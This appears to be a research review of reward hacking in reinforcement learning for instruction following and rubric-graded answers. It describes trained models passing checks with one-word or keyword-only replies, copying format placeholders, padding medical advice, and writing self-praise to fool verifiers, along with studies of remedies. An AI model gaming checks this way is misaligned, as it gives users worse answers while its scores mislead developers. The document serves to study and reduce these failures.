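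In one such case, the task was to explain what a piece of Python code did without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained in three sentences that the function builds a configuration class from another function's parameters. After training, it answered only "config", and both answers passed the check on word use. LLM judges produced all the quality ratings in these experiments, but a preference about style can't plausibly explain the difference in quality between these two answers.

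The same pattern appears in downloadable models. Olmo 3's developers released versions from before and after a final round of reinforcement learning that included verifiable constraints. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers to the IFBench requests. That final round also covered other tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the constraint reward caused the change.

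Pyatkin and colleagues also used the checks to label preference pairs for DPO, with the same prompts as for reinforcement learning. Starting from the same Tülu model, DPO produced less than half the gain of reinforcement learning, with an IFEval score of 79.7 compared with 89.7. They did not report the quality of the DPO model's answers, so it is unclear whether that model learned the same shortcuts.

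### Paying for quality as well

The most direct remedy is to reward something besides the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on general preferences. With V for the constraint reward and S for the reward model's score, the combined reward is:

- V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V, if V is 0 or lower

The threshold was set at 7 because that was close to the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it earns 2 points and a poor one earns 0.5. An answer that misses the constraint earns nothing, however good it is, so it scores lower than a poor answer that meets it. With several constraints the points add up, and a good answer that misses one can outscore a poor answer that meets them all. The flower-shop prompt has four constraints. At 1 point each,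 a string of keywords that meets all four but scores badly with the reward model earns 3.5. A correct solution that misses only the length constraint earns 4, provided the reward model scores it above 7.

After 1,100 steps, the policy scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The mixed reward prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but it kept less than half of the improvement on IFEval and about a quarter of the improvement on IFBench. The AlpacaEval score may also overstate the recovery. If the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge share preferences about style, training on one would raise scores from the other even if the answers were no more useful.

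Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal of quality that needed no reward model or judge. Their starting point is a rule of probability:

log P(answer given request and constraints) = log P(constraints met given answer and request) + log P(answer given request) + a constant

The programs stand in for the first term on the right. The second term, which constraint-only training ignores, measures how natural the text would be as a response to the request alone. "Config" is an improbable response to someone who wants some code explained, so the second term would count against it.

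The starting model can supply that probability, but when the researchers rewarded it directly, the policy learned another shortcut, repeating itself, because a repeated phrase is very easy to predict. Their solution, CALIF, rewards probabilities within a range instead of the highest. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The researchers then calculate each answer's average log-probability per token, given the request without the constraints. The constrained answer's average is the bottom of the range, and the unconstrained answer's average is the top.

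Suppose the floor is −1.5 and the ceiling is −1.0. An answer that meets every constraint gets a reward of 1.1 if its average is between the two, 1 if it is below the floor, and 0 if it is above the ceiling, since text that predictable is probably repetitive. The 0.1 bonus is small, but GRPO rescales rewards by their spread within each group of answers. If every answer in a group meets the constraints and none is above the ceiling, the bonus alone determines which answers training makes more likely.

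These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on IFBench:

| Training | Constraints met | Quality rating | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| With a direct bonus for probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five set-ups, CALIF kept average quality about level and raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, compared with 18 points for the constraint reward alone. CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks that use LLM judges to mark criteria, while constraint-only training beat them in 14. One of these benchmarks, *AdvancedIF* (2025), uses rubrics written by experts. A stronger KL penalty was no substitute for CALIF, because when it was strong enough to preserve the smallest model's quality, constraint satisfaction rose by less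 than one point.

On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with the constraint reward alone. The drop was smaller with CALIF partly because it turned fewer failures into passes. The extra passes under constraint-only training may have involved harder constraints that any model would struggle to meet without losing quality.

Rewarding text that the starting model scores as natural might encourage conventional wording, much as typicality bias among human raters does, though the ceiling should limit this. CALIF barely increased repetition within the smallest model's answers, where the share of unique two-token sequences fell from 71.3% before training to 69.8% after. The experiment did not measure whether answers to different prompts became more alike.

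### Tying content to each section

Goldstein and colleagues instead made the task part of the list of constraints. Their training set, LIFT-Train, contains prompts for documents on topics from Wikipedia, most of them with an outline, and attaches requirements to particular sections. For example, a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships needs a section on history and significance. That section has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. It must also trace the championships back to the first official event and explain why they matter to the sport.

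Programs check the language and the keywords, and an LLM judge checks the content. The judge receives one requirement and the relevant section, and gives a score from 1 to 5, where 4 or more is a pass. Following the outline accounts for 10% of the reward, and the average result on everything else accounts for the remaining 90%.

Goldstein and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful content would score close to zero. The 90% includes keyword and language checks, so if a document had equal numbers of checkable constraints and content requirements, a list of German keywords might still earn nearly half the marks. It could not earn full marks, whereas "China" had already earned the maximum under IFTrain, so writing the chapter could not raise the policy's reward.

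The policy trained on LIFT-Train kept its median answer between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of its high-scoring answers had fewer than 30. The answers might have stayed long just because the prompts asked for whole documents, so the researchers also trained on a version without outlines, in which every requirement applied to the whole response, as in IFTrain. Answers stayed long there too. This is fairly good evidence that the content requirements kept answers from becoming too short, although this version and IFTrain still covered different topics.

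| Benchmark | Change after training on IFTrain | Change after training on LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 points | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each policy improved most on the benchmark closest to its own reward. LIFT-Train prevented a collapse but did not make the model much better at following unfamiliar instructions. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither training set closely, it avoided the small losses that IFTrain caused but raised scores by less than a point.

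The judge is another limitation because it was too lenient. When people checked 305 of its decisions, they found that it had accepted 221 of the 227 sections they considered adequate, but also 45 of the 78 they considered inadequate. Its macro F1 score was 0.73 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that the judge finds with how often it is right when it picks that category, and macro F1 averages the scores for passes and failures.

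A policy trained with such a lenient judge could learn to write sections that appear to cover the required points but don't, and tracking answer length wouldn't detect them. This could account for some of the 39.9-point gain on LIFT's own benchmark, since the same kind of judge marked both the training answers and the test. Giving the judge only the relevant section did help, however. When it had the whole document and the original prompt, it accepted 68 of the 78 inadequate answers.

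### Checking intent and setting traps

The IntentCheck step in *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge to work out what the user wanted and decide whether the answer provides it, ignoring the detailed constraints. Programs check formats and lengths, while the judge separately marks criteria such as writing style. The policy earns a reward only if the answer passes every check. The flower-shop keywords would therefore earn zero if the judge recognised that they didn't provide what the user wanted, whereas the mixed reward could still give them some credit.

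With this reward and a filter to remove prompts that were too easy or too hard, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval, and a 32-billion-parameter version improved from 79.5% to 87.4%. Their averages across twelve tests of general ability barely changed. The quality of the judge mattered. When the smaller model acted as its own judge, it still reached 81.9% on IFEval, but its general average fell by 2.25 points.

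*VerIF* (2025) also supports combining programs with an LLM verifier. Its full system scored 84.5 on IFEval and 72.0 on CFBench, which uses checklists marked by a judge. Without the LLM verifier, the scores were 74.7 and 59.0. Programs do all the marking on IFEval, so the LLM's feedback evidently also helped with constraints that programs can check.

To test whether IntentCheck reduced shortcuts, Guo and colleagues wrote prompts called trip wires, each of which gives the model a chance to use a known trick. For example, a prompt might ask for a blog post title in double angle brackets and give "<<title>>" as the format. A model that returns "<<title>>" passes the check without writing a title. Other trip wires catch dummy list entries, copied section markers and repetition such as "p p p". Results on these prompts never affect the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to avoid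 detection.

The hack rate is the share of trip-wire prompts on which a model uses at least one of these tricks. It peaked at 65.7% when programs alone supplied the reward. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced it from 14.5% to 7.6%, while a KL penalty without IntentCheck left it high. A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with it, so a developer choosing by IFEval score would have picked a model with a higher hack rate.

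Trip wires only detect tricks someone has already thought of. A one-word answer such as "China" would not match any of the patterns Guo and colleagues describe, because it is not a copied placeholder, a dummy list or repeated text.

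## How can a model score higher on a rubric and answer worse?

A rubric can include criteria for content that format checks don't measure. In 2025, several research groups began using rubrics as rewards for open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, applied them to medicine and science. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, used a separate checklist for each instruction. *AdvancedIF* paired a benchmark with a method for training on rubrics.

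Explicit criteria seemed safer than a single opaque score. A reward model might give 2.3 to an answer about chest pain without showing how much of the score came from the advice and how much from the answer's length. A rubric's score breaks down into criteria that a doctor can read, dispute and rewrite. If a model repeatedly fails the criterion about calling an ambulance, its developer also knows what to work on.

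Training on rubrics does raise scores on separate tests. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat, science and medical rubrics and tested it on four benchmarks. One was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians.

| Benchmark | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
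| HealthBench (medical advice) | 34.6 | 53.8 |
| ResearchQA (explaining research) | 60.7 | 79.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 36.4 | 40.7 |

LLM judges score the first three. GPQA Diamond has fixed answers, so the policy can't have gained there by matching a judge's preferences, but the test has only 198 questions and the gain is about nine of them.

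### What a weighted sum pays for

Most rubric training uses a weighted sum, so an answer's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for the lease question has ten criteria of equal weight, and one of them is the sixty-day deadline. An answer that meets the other nine but omits the deadline scores 0.9. An answer that gives the deadline and meets four others scores 0.5, although only this answer could save the tenant a year's rent. It would score higher than the first only if the deadline weighed more than five of the other criteria combined. Medical rubrics often have about thirty criteria, so even more small items can offset a large omission.

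The sum also gives the same credit for easy and difficult criteria of equal weight. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not have, while reminding the patient to drink fluids takes almost none. If each earns one point, a policy will usually learn to include the reminder first.

### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied verifier mistakes and important rubric omissions separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large machine-generated collection. For each subject, they did one training run with a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and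 Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers against the same criteria.

The researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak verifier, start → end | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

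The figures for the strong verifier showed no upward trend. The problem also occurred in larger policies, where medical training with the weak verifier produced a similar rise at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The increase in the share of rejected credits is more informative than its starting level, because a verifier that marks erratically will often change a criterion from unmet to met by mistake, producing some rejected credits even if the policy exploits nothing. The share can also rise because genuine improvements are running out. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's own score kept rising. The HealthBench score followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4 to 29.3 and then falling to 27.7. By both measures, the later steps made the policy worse, though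 it was still better than before training.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs, and the descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. For example, a criterion might require an answer to say that notice must be in writing and at least sixty days early. In the first group, a verifier might accept "give written notice", which meets only half the criterion. In the second, it might infer the deadline from "tell your landlord in good time". In the third, it might accept a general paragraph about ending leases because the topic matches. The strong verifier gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, but the three groups made up nearly the same proportions of each verifier's errors.

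Marking single criteria is hard for other judges too. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 judgements about whether an answer met one criterion, nearly two-thirds of them from AdvancedIF. On the harder part of the collection, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.0%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 84.8%, but it had an advantage because it was one of the two models that settled the correct labels. These figures exaggerate how often judges err in ordinary use, because the collection includes only cases on which four model judges at first disagreed.

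### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier still can't detect a problem that the rubric omits. To look for such problems, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

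The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the judges' instructions put longer answers at a disadvantage. The judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their prompt told them to mark down padding and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. The size of their preference for the original model therefore depends partly on what the researchers asked them to value.

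The factual score also depends on length. The judges' scale gave 5 for one or two false claims and 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with ten claims scores 5 and one with thirty scores 3. When Mahmoud and colleagues counted claims, answers that met more of the rubric's content requirements contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly varied. Making more false claims at about the same rate is a milder fault than becoming less truthful, but the difference may matter little to a patient, who could act on any false claim.

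The rubrics gave the policy an incentive to write more. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they required, and 90.2% of the weight went to including something. Specific statements accounted for about half of the total weight, and the rest of that 90.2% covered topics, lists of items, disclaimers and style. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. An expert can list the facts that an answer about a rash should contain, but not every way it might mislead.

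During training, the share of these "include something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid something" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer, and they rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight goes to avoiding something. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, which they consider consistent with the more balanced rubrics. But the policy was the same one, trained on the same RubricHub criteria, and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric, so the smaller fall must come from the different questions. Balance might still explain why judges with and without the rubric agreed more often on HealthBench, in 58.5% of decided cases compared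 with 27.8%. Testing whether missing penalties cause the damage would require training on rubrics that include them.

### The same criteria, added up differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Its experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, medical rubrics from RubricHub and two HealthBench scores, both assigned by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The coverage score uses the detailed criteria for each conversation, and the appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

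Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. When the researchers repeated the training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

One test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the model either to find out what it needs to know, such as whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation.

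The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
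| Same checklist, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely improved appropriateness. They were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so length may have contributed to the fall. But the policy trained on one overall score wrote much longer answers than the shortened one and scored nearly ten points higher on appropriateness, so length can't explain the difference between those two. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, mainly by keeping the policy close to the original model, but coverage reached only 28.4.

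The appropriateness score fell whichever judge was used, but the size of the drop varied. It fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the same family as the training verifier. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original model's medical answers in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 94%.

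The researchers also tested the reward before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower it at all. Even a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by 1.1. A policy could therefore drop its main advice, add an unexplained medical term and still get a higher reward.

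### Paying for a complete group

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method in which a language model sorts the criteria in each checklist into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in that group, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a rubric has four criteria, and under a weighted sum each one adds 0.1 to the score. If they are grouped instead, an answer earns 0.4 for meeting all four and nothing otherwise. When the policy meets each of the other three half the time, independently, meeting the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05 on average. When it meets each of them 90% of the time, the fourth adds 0.4 × 0.9³, or about 0.29. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for an isolated fact and increases it for the missing piece of a nearly complete answer.

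ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, with a clause stating what makes it fail. One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 |
| Explaining the possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the tests to expect | 36 |
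| Communicating clearly | 20 |

An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the first group, however many other details about emergencies it includes. But the scores for the four groups are still added together, so if that answer passes the other three, it earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. Passing some groups can still make up for failing another, just as individual criteria could offset each other before they were grouped. This helps explain why ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost.

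All-or-nothing scoring may not be essential either. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well, at 36.3, and so did a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10. In both alternatives, no single criterion adds a fixed number of points by itself.

The experiments also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding a criterion that the policy should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness under the ordinary weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, and neither addition hurt coverage. The new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement on them was likely. Still, the results are direct evidence that a missing requirement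 contributed to the problem, and that developers can address both causes together.

None of these policies regained the original model's 54.1. That score slightly overstates how good the original model was, because its cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria. Supervised fine-tuning did better. A model trained to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. Picking the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, but the example answers may also have been better than anything the small model would have written. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond.

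### Why did the creative writing improve?

In blind comparisons of writing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the policy trained on the weighted sum over the original model in every decided pair, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 98.6% of them. The trained policy's score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative writing benchmark. Its score on four general criteria for appropriateness, which fell in medicine, science and dialogue, rose by 16 points in writing.

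The simplest explanation is that the writing got better. A model with 4 billion parameters may produce thin stories and reports, and criteria that ask for a setting, a conflict or supporting details could lead it to write fuller ones. Extra material also does less harm in a story than in advice to a worried parent, because it doesn't delay an urgent decision. The researchers suggest that models trained on writing may integrate new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they leave the question open.

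The rubrics and the judges may also favor the same kind of prose, since models wrote or selected much of what the policy learned to satisfy and also judged the results. GPT models rated near-nonsense as more literary in Christoph Heilig's tests, so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that a reader would enjoy the prose. The four appropriateness criteria can't show this either. They cover whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the context, avoids needless material and separates fact from uncertainty, and a story full of stock images could do well on all of them.

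Blind comparisons of one pair of stories at a time would also miss repetition across stories, so human readers would need to compare whole sets. Until they do, the result is evidence against the claim that rubric training generally makes answers worse, but it doesn't show that the training taught the model to write well.

### How far can model judges be trusted here?

Most of the evidence that these policies got worse comes from language models. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers against them. Neither team had doctors or patients compare the trained model with the original.

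Both teams checked their judges against existing human labels. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.62 with physicians, while physicians averaged 0.65 with each other. The gap was much wider on complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts. The strong training verifier scored 80 on the same test and the weak one 75 to 76, so the weak verifier is modestly less reliable than the panel by human standards too.

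Model judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones. The medical result is more believable in that respect, because a bias towards length can't explain it, though the instructions about padding may account for some of the preference.

In science, the two blind judges reached opposite conclusions. Among decided pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy about 99% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original about 90% of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the criteria one by one, almost none of the trained policy's preferred answers passed the criterion on needless material, compared with 35% to 42% of the original model's answers to the same questions. Its overall preference evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the padding. Whether those science answers are worse depends on the reader, and a researcher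 surveying a field might well prefer them.

### Dropping criteria, or stopping sooner

Several remedies change how training uses the rubric without changing the rubric itself. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all sixteen answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

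Randomly dropping criteria during training doesn't change which answers score best on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. One answer might lead by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four criteria. If training drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 2 points. The first is always either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Noisy rewards slow learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

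They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. These are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Best score without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average with 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the ordinary policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the policy with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4. Removing similarly worded criteria together helped further, since a near-duplicate of a removed criterion could otherwise keep rewarding the same behavior. Another method gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the sixteen answers, but it finished at 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below ordinary training.

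The first column of the table suggests an even simpler remedy, which is to stop ordinary training at its peak. A developer who did this would have done better than one who used dropout and kept training. Picking the best of many noisy checks overstates the peak somewhat, but the difference on ResearchQA is about ten points. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training verifier's score keeps rising and a stronger judge is expensive.

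Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log P(answer given prompt) − average log P(answer given prompt and rubric)

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write with the rubric. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could therefore use the gap to detect when training with a weak verifier has stopped producing useful improvements. The gap doesn't show whether the rubric is incomplete, because it measures progress towards answers written for that same rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving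 until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Balancing the kinds of criteria

Xia and colleagues broke down the total score by sorting the chat criteria into five kinds: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary training, the total score rose while the score on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. Those criteria had little weight, so the policy could do worse on them with little loss to its total score.

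Their method compares the answers to a prompt separately on each kind of criterion. It adjusts the scores within each kind for their average and spread, as GRPO does for whole rewards, then averages the results across kinds with equal weights. A plain average, with no adjustment for spread, would let a kind with a single criterion, scored 0 or 1, decide most comparisons, because the score for a kind with twenty criteria might vary only between 0.6 and 0.7. When the researchers tried a plain average on chat, the late Arena-Hard score fell from 67.4 to 64.8, whereas their method raised it to 72.5.

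On medical questions, where the weights were already more even, the method scored 55.7 on HealthBench, about the same as Rubric Dropout's 55.5. Both improved on the ordinary reward's 53.8. Answers to the chat benchmark still grew longer late in training, though they averaged about 4,500 at the last check instead of 5,200.

The largest improvement on chat came from a reward model trained on general preferences instead of the rubric. Used alone, it reached 77.1 on Arena-Hard, nearly ten points above the rubric reward. Combining the balanced criteria with the part of this model's score that the rubric couldn't predict brought the result to 79.6. Preferences between whole answers may capture qualities that a list of criteria misses. But Arena-Hard also has an LLM judge choose between whole answers, which gives a preference model an advantage that might not carry over to medical advice.

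### Repairing the rubric

*AdvancedIF*'s researchers saw models write lengthy praise of their own answers to fool the verifier, so they added a fixed set of criteria, which catch only tricks that are already known.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, and a second model confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checked only the city's name, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia received full marks.

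The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine tests, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better wording.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% to 39.6%). After the correction for length, the policy trained on repaired rubrics led 33.6% to 31.9%, so its wins depended less on longer answers. GPT-4.1 judged all of these comparisons. The researchers did not test whether quality declined late in training, when most of the damage from weak verifiers appeared in the other experiments.

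A policy may also learn tricks during training that the attacking model never tried. Mahmoud and colleagues point to methods that update the rubric during training, for instance by comparing pairs of the policy's current answers to find new criteria. Such a method could add a penalty for padding once the policy starts to pad its answers. Updating the rubric also makes scores from different stages of training harder to compare, because they are based on different criteria.

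Some recent evaluations penalise long answers on HealthBench, which makes it harder for a model to rank higher by covering everything. Developers who train against the same penalty will probably get shorter answers. But the parent of the feverish baby needs a clear referral near the top, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the policy that had to write less was hardly better at providing one.

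## Has this changed what released models write?

Most of the models that learned these shortcuts were small and built for research, not for use as products. Released models have odd habits too, but outsiders can rarely trace one to a training signal because developers seldom publish their rewards. The strongest evidence would come from training a model twice, with and without the suspected signal, and comparing how often the habit appears. None of the developers discussed here published such a test, so every case relies on weaker evidence.

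### Goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, then new in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those words too. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after a large percentage rise, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

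With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common, and most of them appeared when users chose ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt (standing instructions sent with every conversation) told the model to be playful, wise and "unapologetically nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

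The system prompt explains part of this, since a model told to use language playfully may well mention goblins. But mentions also seemed to grow from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect its training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers the models wrote during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score answers with either word higher.

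This is the closest public match to conspicuous style-matching. The instruction asked for a playful manner, mentioning a goblin is an obvious sign of one, and answers that mentioned goblins earned more reward. OpenAI admits that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and it became tiresome only through repetition.

The 76.2% figure gives the direction of the reward's preference but not its size. There must have been at least 21 datasets, because 16 out of 21 is the smallest split that rounds to 76.2%. A reward unaffected by goblins would do that well about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though it becomes more plausible if OpenAI examined many rewards before noticing this one. A bigger uncertainty is that answers mentioning goblins were probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured the jokes rather than the goblins. Replacing only the creature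 word and scoring the answer again would separate the two, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon. In either case, training would have made goblins more common.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, so it didn't immediately explain the goblins in other answers. Staff tracked how often goblins were mentioned during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions quadrupled from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might also have quadrupled from 0.02% to 0.08% of other answers. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and an adjustment that makes a word more likely after one prompt can easily make it more likely after others.

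The habit could also spread by imitation. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model that imitates such examples can pick up the habit even if training no longer rewards it.

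OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, so the Nerdy system prompt can't have been responsible. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording, which bans six creatures by name and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction doesn't remove the habit from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets the model mention goblins again.

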